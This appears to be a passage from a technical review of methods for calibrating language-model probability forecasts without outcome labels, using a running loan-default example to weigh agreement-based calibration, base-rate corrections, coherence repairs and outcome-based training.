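Several methods from 2026 assume that an answer is more likely to be right if the model gives it repeatedly. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, ask a model each question twice and record whether the two final answers match. They then use isotonic regression to map the model's confidence to the rate at which its answers match, using the matches in place of labels. After that, the model has to answer each new question only once.

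The method works well on mathematics and factual questions. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the average ECE was 19.7% for raw token probabilities and between 6.9% and 8.4% after the correction, depending on the version. The same procedure reached 5.1% when the correct answers were available.

Zollo and colleagues also show that the remaining error is at most the sum of two gaps, one between the adjusted confidence and the rate of agreement, and one between the rate of agreement and the rate of correct answers. Using more questions shrinks the first gap but doesn't affect the second. The map also doesn't always transfer well between datasets. When they fitted the simplest version on one mathematics dataset and used it on another, the average ECE was 14.0%, worse than the 10.1% without correction.

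*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by retraining the model. It samples several answers to each question and trains the model to state, as its confidence, the share of samples that gave the same answer. This reduced ECE by an average of 71% across eight benchmarks. The model could learn to give the same wrong answer every time with confidence near 100%, so *TTCL* bases the targets partly on samples from earlier in training. On one set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 90.6% to 35.2%, but the model was right only 3.5% of the time, so it was still far too confident.

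Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, avoid repeated sampling because it fails when a model is consistently wrong. They ask the model whether its answer is true, and train its stated confidence towards the probability it gives to "True". Models tend to affirm whatever answer they see, so the researchers compare that probability with those the model gives to alternative answers. ECE fell by 56% to 78% in four small models. However, the researchers chose those four because this self-check was already better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, and finding that out requires labels.

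All these methods calibrate confidence in an answer, not the probability of an event. Suppose a loan has a 25% chance of failing, and the lender repeatedly asks the model whether the loan will fail. The best answer is "no" every time, because the loan will probably not fail. If the model always gives that answer, a layer fitted to agreement would put the chance of failure at 0% instead of 25%. Asking for a percentage doesn't help, because answers of 16%, 17% and 18% agree closely and are all too low.

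### Comparing the model with a calibrated reference

An outside source of information can reveal a bias that all the model's answers share. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a strong but badly calibrated model with a calibrated reference predictor, which may be much less informative. The method involves checking for contradictions between the two predictors.

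In their example, a model forecasts whether investments will double in value. It gives 10% to half of them (group A) and 70% to the other half (group B), for an average of 40%. The reference gives every investment 50%, which the analyst knows is the true overall rate. The two predictors can't both be calibrated, because a calibrated model's average forecast must equal the overall rate.

The method considers every pair of forecasts that the reference allows, which here means every pair with an average of 50%, and picks the pair closest to the model's own. If squared error measures the distance, the closest pair is 20% and 80%, so the layer adds 10 points to both forecasts. The analyst never needs to know which investments doubled. The next table shows what happens to the part of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration, for three possible pairs of true rates:

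| True rates in groups A and B | With forecasts of 10% and 70% | With forecasts of 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The improvement is 0.01 in every row and would be the same for any other true rates that average 50%. Individual forecasts can still get worse. In the last row, group A's error falls from 40 points to 30, but group B's rises from 20 to 30.

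Kong and colleagues prove that an improvement of this kind is possible exactly when the two predictors cannot both be calibrated. If both could be calibrated, the model might already be right, and any change would then make it worse. If the model had forecast 20% and 80% from the start, its average would match the reference, and the method would not change its forecasts even if the true rate in both groups was 50%.

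The guarantee also depends on the reference. If the true overall rate were 40% instead of 50%, the model's average would have been right, and the correction would add a 10-point bias. An imperfect reference can still help, since adding 10 points lowers the Brier score as long as the true rate is above 45%, halfway between the two averages. Kong and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows.

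They tested the method on three openly available model families with about 8 billion parameters each. The models to correct were the versions trained to follow instructions, which tend to be overconfident. The references were the base models, the versions from before that training, which are usually less accurate but better calibrated. The ECE fell by more than 40% on all the benchmarks. These are the results for one set of multiple-choice questions:

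| Model family | Base model (reference) | Instruction-following model | After label-free correction | After temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 12.7% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 25.3% | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 5.3% | 16.6% | 2.2% | 4.5% |

For two of the three families, the method did better than temperature scaling fitted to labels. It did much worse for Llama, even though Llama's base model was the best calibrated of the three references. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the base model's many low-confidence answers, which provide little information about which questions are easy. An earlier label-free method reached 4.5% for Llama. It fits a temperature that brings the model's probabilities close to the base model's on questions where both choose the same answer.

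A base model isn't always a good reference. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they studied. These experiments, too, tested confidence in answers rather than the probability of events. Vendors of leading commercial models also don't usually offer the base version.

### Using a known base rate

A lender can apply the same idea without a second model. If 40% of restaurants fail, the lender can use 40% as the reference forecast for every restaurant. The lender then finds the constant that, when added to the logit of each of the model's restaurant forecasts, brings their average to 40%. The method of Kong and colleagues reduces to this adjustment when the reference is a single rate and log loss replaces squared error as the measure of distance.

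Known rates can correct errors that ordinary recalibration misses. In the previous section's example, the model's errors for restaurants and software firms cancelled out, so a layer fitted to all the outcomes together changed nothing. Suppose a third of the loans in each industry have each of the three stated probabilities. The overall failure rates are then 40% for restaurants and 20% for software firms, and those two numbers are enough to produce these corrections:

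| Stated chance of failure | Restaurants, corrected | Restaurants, true | Software firms, corrected | Software firms, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22% | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| 25% | 35% | 35% | 16% | 15% |
| 50% | 62% | 60% | 36% | 40% |

With a 20% threshold, the lender now makes the right decision about every group in the table. It reviews the restaurants that the model put at 15% and skips the software firms that the model put at 25%.

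However, one failure rate per industry can determine only one constant for that industry. Suppose 25% of restaurants fail in another region, and the model puts half of them at 15% and half at 35%. The average is already correct, so the layer changes nothing. The two forecasts could be right, or every restaurant could have a 25% risk, in which case the lender wrongly skips half the reviews. Separate rates for new and established restaurants might reveal the error, if the lender can find them. The lender can't tell from a base rate whether the forecasts are too close together or too far apart, so it still needs outcomes to fit a slope.

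The failure rate used for the correction has to describe the lender's own loans. National statistics include businesses that the lender would have turned down, and they may count failures over one year when the loans run for five. Suppose the model predicts an average failure rate of 17% for restaurants and the national rate is 25%, but this lender screens applicants carefully and only 12% of its restaurants fail. Correcting the average to 25% would raise the error from 5 points to 13. The lender couldn't tell from the scores alone that the model's average might be closer to the true rate than the official figure.

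A base rate still requires someone to count outcomes, but the lender doesn't need to know which of its loans failed. It also needs far fewer finished loans, meaning loans that have reached the end of their terms, than the roughly 4,000 needed for a precise calibration curve. If about 5% of loans fail, a random sample of 400 finished loans gives the rate to within about 2 percentage points. A lender with only a few hundred finished loans in an industry can use its own failure rate to correct the average and leave the slope at 1 until it has more.

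## Does making probabilities consistent make them correct?

A loan's chances of failure and repayment must sum to 100%, and a lender can adjust a model's answers to fit that rule without knowing any outcomes or failure rates. This adjustment removes asked-event bias and can make forecasts slightly more accurate. But it does not correct optimism or pessimism, and it can move an individual forecast further from the truth.

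### Dutch books

The traditional test of coherence treats each stated probability as the price of a bet. Suppose a model gives a loan a 60% chance of failing and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of being repaid. A ticket that pays 1 unit if the loan fails then costs 0.60, and one that pays 1 unit if the borrower repays costs 0.55. A gambler who sells one of each collects 1.15 and pays out 1, because exactly one of the two events will happen. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a Dutch book exists exactly when the forecasts are incoherent.

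Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a gambler can guarantee per unit of total stake:

profit = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. For the loan, the best stakes are −½ on each event, and the guaranteed profit is 0.075.

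The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. The coherent pair closest to 60% and 55% is 52.5% and 47.5%, so each forecast has to move 7.5 points. The two numbers match because the distance to the closest coherent set limits the guaranteed profit. If any coherent set of forecasts were true, the gambler's average profit per unit staked would be at most the largest gap between those forecasts and the model's. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average, so it can't exceed that gap for any coherent set, including the closest one. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that the gambler can always reach this limit.

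The true probabilities are coherent, so if a model's answers have an incoherence of 7.5 points, at least one of them is wrong by 7.5 points or more. Answers with zero incoherence can still be inaccurate. For a single inverted pair, incoherence equals half the absolute value of Skew, which is the size of the asked-event bias. Like Skew, it can't detect valence bias.

### Coherence in fifteen models

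Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about the next day's return on a stock. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The researchers divided possible returns into four bands, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below zero. Alone or in combination, these bands gave 14 events, and the models estimated each event's probability in a separate conversation. The researchers collected 365,100 answers across 100 combinations of stock and date. About 95% of the answers came from gpt-oss-120b, which they used to test different prompts.

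In one case, gpt-oss-120b gave a 40% chance of a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations and a 38.33% chance of one between 0 and 1. It should therefore have given 78.33% for a return between −1 and 1, but it gave 81.67%. A bettor who spreads the 3.34-point gap over three bets makes a guaranteed profit of 1.1 points.

Average incoherence ranged from 0.2 points for gpt-oss-120b to 19.9 points for Mistral Small 3.2, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because daily returns are so hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave each event its usual frequency would score about 0.205, and hardly anyone could do much better. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Some of the models may have seen the returns in training, which could have affected their Brier scores.

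Coherence on one task does not reliably predict coherence on another. In Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, gpt-oss-120b had an average Skew of +6.3, which means its incoherence was at least 3.1 points, about fifteen times its incoherence on the stock questions. The stock questions include 60 past returns that the model can use to calculate frequencies, while the scenarios require judgement, as loan files do.

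### What changes coherence

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how coherent gpt-oss-120b's answers were. Asking about an event and its opposite in the same prompt made the answers more coherent, and asking about all 14 events together removed nearly all of the incoherence. Asking about two events without that logical connection made the answers less coherent. These comparisons did not measure accuracy. If a model estimates the chance of failure and subtracts it from 100% to get the chance of success, the two answers will sum to 100% however wrong the estimate is. The model might also still overstate the chance of whichever event the prompt names first, and this bias would no longer be detectable from the sum. A lender who wants to measure asked-event bias should therefore ask the two questions in separate prompts.

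Averaging up to five answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. The incoherence came mostly from consistent error rather than random variation.

Adding the frequency of each band over the past 60 days to the prompt made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to count the frequencies itself and then adjust them made the answers much less coherent, perhaps because it counted or adjusted differently for different questions. Adding the company's name made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made them much less coherent. A headline may contain useful information, so a lender who chose the prompt with the most coherent answers might leave out facts that would improve the forecasts.

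Most of the irrelevant notes that Andrews and Sarkar tried also raised incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. In one note, the person asking said they had had coffee, and in another they said their phone battery was at 70%. In one of the most harmful notes, the person was optimistic about the stock. In another, they said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. If such a remark pulls every answer towards 70%, it can raise the probabilities of both an event and its opposite. Loan officers' notes often contain remarks like these. However, the researchers tested the prompts on only one model and only on stock returns.

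### Averaging an inverted pair

The simplest repair is to use the midpoint of the inverted pair. In the loan example, averaging the 60% chance of failure with the 45% implied by the repayment answer gives 52.5%, which leaves 47.5% for repayment. Averaging removes asked-event bias if that bias is the same size in both questions, but it does not remove valence bias.

Whether this helps depends on how the two biases combine. Here are two cases in which the true chance of failure is 25% and the lender reviews loans at 20% or more:

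| | Stated chance of failure | Stated chance of repayment | Failure after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates the named event by 4 points, optimistic by 4 | 17% | 75% | 21% |
| Overstates the named event by 2 points, optimistic by 10 | 17% | 87% | 15% |

In the first case, averaging removes half the error, which is enough for the lender to review the loan. In the second, the two biases had partly cancelled out in the failure question, so removing one makes the estimate worse. Without outcomes or a known failure rate, a lender can't tell how optimistic the model is, and so which case applies.

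Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare this kind of repair to surveying. A surveyor's measured angles and distances never fit together perfectly, so the surveyor adjusts them until they satisfy the laws of geometry. Lindley and his co-authors assume that a person has coherent probabilities in mind but reports them with random errors. If the errors are independent and typically the same size, the best repair has the smallest total squared change. For example, someone's probabilities for five possible causes of their own death added up to 83%, so the repair raised each by 3.4 points. Answers the person is less sure of should change more.

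When the errors in an inverted pair are independent, averaging also halves their variance. But the method assumes the errors average to zero, and the paper leaves bias to a future generalisation.

Lindley and colleagues also show how a record of past performance can change the repaired probabilities. In their example, a person gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 30%, which the repair changes to 65% and 35%. If an observer also knows how this person's estimates have differed between events that happened and events that didn't, the observer can justify raising the 65% to 77%. This second change is a recalibration and requires outcomes, whereas the change from 60% to 65% needs only logic and the assumption about errors.

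### What logic guarantees

Averaging an inverted pair always reduces the total squared error over both questions. For the answers of 60% and 55%, the total falls from 0.4625 to 0.4513 if the loan fails and from 0.5625 to 0.5513 if the borrower repays. The reduction is 2 × 0.075² = 0.01125 either way.

On a graph with the chance of failure on one axis and the chance of repayment on the other, the coherent pairs, which add up to 100%, lie on a straight line from 100% failure to 100% repayment. The actual outcome is always at one end of that line. Averaging moves the model's answers to the nearest point on the line. That point is closer to both ends than the original answers were, so it is closer to the actual outcome, whichever that is.

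In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove a general version of this result. For every incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better total score whatever happens. This holds for any proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, such as the Brier score or log loss. They also prove that no other set always scores at least as well as a coherent one. We can therefore use logic to replace an incoherent forecast with a coherent one, but not to choose between coherent forecasts. A forecast of 52.5% failure and 47.5% repayment is coherent, and so is one of 1% and 99%.

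The guarantee also applies only to the total, but a lender usually acts only on the failure forecast. If the loan with the 60% forecast fails, lowering the forecast to 52.5% raises the squared error on that question from 0.16 to 0.23. Over many loans with the same two answers, averaging improves the failure forecasts only if fewer than 56.25% of the loans fail.

### Repairing a working forecasting system

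Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs on ForecastBench, a set of questions from prediction markets and public databases. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with web search. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, including its opposite, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and events where one implies another. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote also wins by at least 1%, so the first can't be more likely than the second.

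The researchers then tested the repairs on 1,587 questions. The table shows the change from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. Complement error is the average squared difference between 100% and the sum of the probabilities given to an event and its opposite.

| Repair | Brier score | Complement error | Trained on outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts (projection) | −2.8% | −100% | No |
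| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | No |
| Multiply each logit by √3 | +1.7% | +61% | No |
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −76% | No |
| Have GPT-5.1 revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them | −5.8% | −22% | No |
| Train a smaller model to revise the forecasts | −9.3% | −89% | Yes |

Projection and the request to GPT-5.1 both produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but one improved accuracy slightly and the other reduced it. Yuan and colleagues calculated these Brier scores only on the original questions, so the guarantee, which covers the total over all related questions, doesn't apply.

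An equal average may also be a poor choice because the two answers can differ in quality. The original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152, while the forecasts for the opposite events scored 0.176. Since these are the same events with the outcomes reversed, a coherent forecaster would get the same score on both. The more accurate answer should get more weight, but identifying it requires known outcomes.

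Alur and colleagues corrected for hedging by multiplying the logits by √3, which can widen an existing inconsistency. If a model gives 60% and 55% for two outcomes whose probabilities should sum to 100%, the correction raises them to 66.9% and 58.6%, and the excess over 100% grows from 15 to 25.5 percentage points.

Adding an intercept can make consistent probabilities inconsistent. Suppose a lender raises every logit by 0.49 because its forecasts of failure are too low. If the model gives a 17% chance of failure and an 83% chance of repayment, the recalibration layer changes these to 25% and 89%, which add up to 114%. The lender should instead apply the layer only to the failure forecast and subtract the result from 100% to get the chance of repayment.

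The best result, a 9.3% improvement, came from a version of the open model Qwen3.6-35B that Yuan and colleagues trained for this purpose. The training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy on questions with known outcomes, consistency between related forecasts, and closeness to the original forecasts. Because it required known outcomes, a lender with no finished loans couldn't train such a model on its own cases.

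The consistency goal doesn't seem to have caused the improvement in accuracy. Without it, the forecasts were less consistent, but the Brier score still improved by 9.7%, which was not significantly different from the improvement with it. Removing the related questions also made little difference to accuracy, with an improvement of 8.9%. But when the model could no longer read the reasoning behind the forecasts, the improvement fell to 2.7%, about the same as from projection.

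Some of the improvement may be possible without outcome data. GPT-5.1 improved the score by 5.8% just by reading the reasoning, and averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%. Their differences from the trained model's 9.3% could be due to chance. Averaging probably helped more here than in the stock study because repeated web searches can turn up different evidence. However, none of these Brier scores measures whether a repair removed a directional bias.

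### Why coherent models tend to be more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, also found that more consistent models tend to be more accurate. They tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, and compared each model's violations of ten consistency checks with its Brier score. The strength of the relationship depended heavily on the check. One check tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both A and B. Violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles.

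The check that uses inverted pairs was much less reliable. Its correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models with more coherent pairs tended to be slightly less accurate. A lender who has only inverted pairs therefore has little reason to choose the model whose pairs come closest to 100%.

One reason for the overall relationship is that more capable models tend to do better at both logic and forecasting. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions. The other reason is that incoherence is itself a form of error. The squared error of a set of forecasts is at least as large as its squared distance from the nearest coherent set, so a very incoherent model can't be very accurate. This may explain why the correlation was so high in the stock study. When no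 model can predict the outcomes well, differences in accuracy come mostly from avoidable errors, and incoherence measures some of those.

Neither reason implies that making a particular model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved. A model can pass several checks, including the one for inverted pairs, by answering 50% to every question.

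Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are coherent, so they would pass any consistency check.

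## Can the bias be trained out of the model?

A developer can reduce a model's bias through training, but for most kinds of bias the developer needs recorded outcomes, just as a lender does to fit a recalibration layer. The correction may not hold for subjects outside the training data, and the next version of the model may have a different bias.

Correcting the model has advantages over correcting its output. One change reaches every user, including small lenders with too few finished loans to fit their own layer. Because the model reads the whole loan file, training could also fix errors that run in opposite directions for restaurants and software firms, which a single layer can't do. Developers also control the training that seems to produce some of the bias.

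### How chat training changes the bias

Cho and Koshiyama compared the Skew of eleven openly available base models with that of the same models after chat training, which teaches them to follow instructions and hold conversations:

| Model | Base | After chat training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
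| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Chat training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Skew is twice the asked-event bias, so that bias fell by about 3 to 8 points in the Qwen models and rose by about 8 to 20 points in the Llama models.

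Cho and Koshiyama describe Qwen's chat training as compressing the bias, but that description fits only three of the five models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B ended close to zero. Qwen3-4B started close to zero and ended at −15.5, and Qwen3-1.7B moved even further from zero. The training seems to have pushed every Qwen model in the same direction, whether or not that made its answers more coherent.

The base models' scores are also unreliable. Only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were in a usable format, and only 10.6% of the answers from Mistral's base model were. Even a usable answer may not be a judgment of the scenario, because a base model continues text and may not treat the prompt as a question. A model that wrote "33" every time would have a Skew of −34, almost the same as Llama-3.2-1B's, without judging any scenario. If that is what happened, chat training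 taught the model to answer the question and didn't reverse an existing bias.

The cause of the split between families is unknown. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's training rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. Because Skew doesn't measure valence bias, the comparison can't show whether chat training made any of these models more optimistic.

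Some released models have very little asked-event bias. Across six languages, Gemma-4-31B's Skew ranged from +0.9 to +3.2 and Qwen3-32B's from −3.3 to −0.3. A developer could train a model to reduce this bias without using outcomes, by rewarding pairs of answers that sum to 100%, but would need them to remove valence bias.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer earns a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. A common reward for a forecast p is the Brier score with a minus sign, −(p − y)², where y is the outcome, 1 or 0. If the true probability is q, the expected reward is

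−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

Only the term −(p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is highest when p = q. For a loan with a 25% risk of failure, a forecast of 25% scores −0.1875 on average and a forecast of 17% scores −0.1939. No other forecast does better than 25%, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking rewards don't have this property. Suppose the reward were −|p − y|, the distance between forecast and outcome with a minus sign. For a loan with a 25% risk of default, a forecast of 25% would earn −0.375 on average and a forecast of 0% would earn −0.25. The model would learn to forecast 0%, which means the loan is certain to be repaid.

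The Brier reward also directly penalises directional bias. The derivative of the reward with respect to the forecast p is −2(p − y), which is −2 times the signed error. If a model's forecasts are too high on average, lowering them all by a small amount increases the total reward, until the average signed error on the training cases is zero. The same applies within any group of cases the model can recognise from the file, such as restaurants.

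However, a single outcome provides little evidence of the bias. When a loan with a 25% risk is repaid, a forecast of 17% receives a reward 0.034 higher than a forecast of 25%. When the loan fails, the reward for the 17% forecast is 0.126 lower. Three quarters of such loans are repaid, so the accurate forecast usually gets the lower reward, though its average reward is 0.0064 higher. It would take about 470 finished loans for that average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

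### Training on resolved events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability. It saw the questions in chronological order and only once, because repeating them let it memorise the outcomes. In a second experiment, the researchers added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

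The larger version forecast the outcomes of 1,265 later questions, with seven forecasts combined for each. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, and its ECE was 6.2%, compared with 8.9%. Polymarket's prices did better on both measures, at 0.151 and 4.3%. Neither measure shows the direction of the remaining error.

Their work also shows how training could create a directional bias. GRPO, a standard algorithm, generates several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose a group contains only two forecasts, 17% and 25%, for the loan with a 25% risk. Dividing by the spread turns the better reward into +1 and the worse one into −1, however close they were. The 17% forecast gets +1 when the loan is repaid and −1 when it fails, which averages 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. Training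 would push the model towards lower forecasts, even though the original reward is higher on average for 25%.

This kind of overconfidence did appear. Standard GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% when the researchers left out the division. If most of a lender's loans are repaid, the division would tend to make the predicted chances of default too low.

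Turtel and colleagues also left out the division in their 2026 comparison of scoring rules. They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved news questions and tested it on the 965 described earlier. ECE fell from 11.0% to 5.7% with the Brier reward and to 4.3% with a reward based on log loss. They used a statistical model to split the improvement into less systematic bias, less random noise and better use of information. Lower bias accounted for about 60% of the estimated improvement with either reward.

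This is good evidence that training on outcomes can reduce directional bias on real events, although the study gives only the size of the bias, not its direction. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did, so the original's forecasts were probably too high. But 27.0% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened, so the model could have removed much of its bias just by learning that about a quarter of such questions resolve "yes". That wouldn't help with questions where half do.

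Igoe and colleagues provide clearer evidence about directional bias. Half of their biology hypotheses were true, so an unbiased model's forecasts should average 50%. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B's forecasts averaged less, and training with a Brier reward moved the average close to 50%. Unlike a Platt map, training also improved the ranking of hypotheses. The best trained version gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5.

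When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, calibration carried over but the improvement in ranking mostly didn't. Measured by Brier score, the model kept 70% of the fully trained version's performance on drug experiments but only 26% on genetic associations. Even the calibration result may be too favourable, because all three areas had the same base rate, and a lender's base rate could be very different.

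Another problem with training on resolved questions is that the model may already have read the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) raises this concern and warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that merely justifies what happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the first problem by training on questions that are still open and giving the reward when they resolve. Its forecasts improved over eight days of training. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds a reward for answers in a valid format and proves that, under its assumptions, this doesn't change which forecasts are best.

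### Adding calibration to fine-tuning

Other methods change the fine-tuning itself, usually to prevent overconfidence. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often doesn't work on another, so developers should build the adjustment into training. Their method trains the model on labelled answers while choosing settings that increase the entropy of its predictions, which means it spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers. The entropy part needs no labels. They report good calibration on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with the clearest advantage on subjects outside the training data.

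This method isn't designed to correct directional bias. With two possible answers, entropy is highest at 50%, so increasing it tends to raise a 17% forecast and lower an 83% forecast. Raising the forecast for a loan rated at 17% would help if the true risk were 25%, but it would increase the error if the true risk were 10%. The method includes a shift for each answer, like the intercept in Platt scaling, but sets it to increase entropy rather than to match observed frequencies.

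*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration is often best early in fine-tuning, after which accuracy improves only slightly while ECE rises. The method saves a copy of the model from that early stage and penalises later versions for moving away from its predictions. It uses labelled data to choose when to save the copy, and the paper evaluates the result by ECE. If the early copy already understated the risk of failure, the penalty would tend to preserve that bias.

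### Correcting the model from its internal state

A developer can also adjust the model's answer without changing its weights, by using its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a small neural network to do this for multiple-choice questions. The network uses the activations for each possible answer to predict y − p, the signed error with its sign reversed. The method adds this prediction to the model's probability and ensures the adjusted probabilities sum to 100%.

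For example, the model might give a loan 17% for "fail" and 83% for "survive". If the network predicts that the 17% is 8 points too low and the 83% is 8 points too high, the method returns 25% and 75%. Unlike an ordinary recalibration layer, the method could correct a 17% forecast for another loan differently, because the activations would differ.

Miao and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters each and used between 8,400 and 10,000 labelled questions for each of their networks. On a general knowledge test, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 18.5% to 3.3%. On a reading test, its ECE was already about 3% and barely changed, but its accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. The method also reduced ECE by an average of 49% on four other sets of questions without retraining. The gains were smaller on tasks that needed very different reasoning, and the researchers note that labels may be unavailable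 in some subjects and languages.

These results don't show that the network can remove a directional bias from forecasts, even though it predicts a signed quantity. It learned to recognise correct answers to questions that already had one. Training it to correct forecasts of loan failure would require data on finished loans and access to the model's activations. Users of commercial models generally don't have that access.

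### What developers don't know about their users

Developers have far more computing power than a lender, but they don't have data on how the lender's loans turned out. A loan file may not show how strictly the lender screens applicants or how it handles late payments, and both affect how many loans fail. Training on public events can't teach the model these things.

Training that reduces one bias can worsen another. Spiro's three models overstated the chance of events in Metaculus questions, so a developer might train a model to give lower probabilities. If the same model already understates the chance of business failures, the training would increase that error unless the model learned to treat the two kinds of question differently.

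Developers don't know their users' costs either. This wouldn't matter if training produced correct probabilities, which work with any threshold. But training is limited, and different scoring rules reduce errors in different parts of the scale. Of the rules that Turtel and colleagues compared in 2026, one puts the most weight on low probabilities and another on probabilities near 50%. ECE was 4.5% with the first and 9.5% with the second, but each had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance. A lender with a 20% threshold would probably prefer the first rule, while one with a threshold near 50% might not.

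### When the model changes

Even an improved model can cause errors if the lender keeps its old layer. Suppose the lender's layer adds 0.49 to every logit, which raises 17% to the correct figure of 25%. The developer then releases a version that gives 25% without correction, and the old layer raises this to 35%. With a 20% threshold, the lender would now review loans with a true risk as low as 13%.

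Recent versions have changed by more than that on a different task. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using the same prompt each time. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% on the "accept" side, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 10% that way. No paper moved from "reject" to "accept". On 60 papers, the share rated "accept" fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

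Telling the models in the prompt that about 30% of papers are accepted didn't fix this. The two Claude versions still differed by 79 points on a smaller set of papers. These are ratings, not probabilities, and the conference won't announce its decisions until 16 December 2026, so it isn't yet clear which version is closer to the truth. But a threshold chosen for one version would not have worked for the other.

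The two Claude versions agreed much more on which papers were stronger. When Guo counted each version's top-ranked 30% of papers as accepted, the versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings. Fixing the share of accepted papers resembles correcting a model's average to a known failure rate.

Other changes are harder to repair. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models that scored research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Gemma version was stricter on a set of test cases, but the difference was unclear on a broader set. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the broader set the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each proposal. A single map from old scores to new ones could correct the average difference between versions, but it accounted for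 less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

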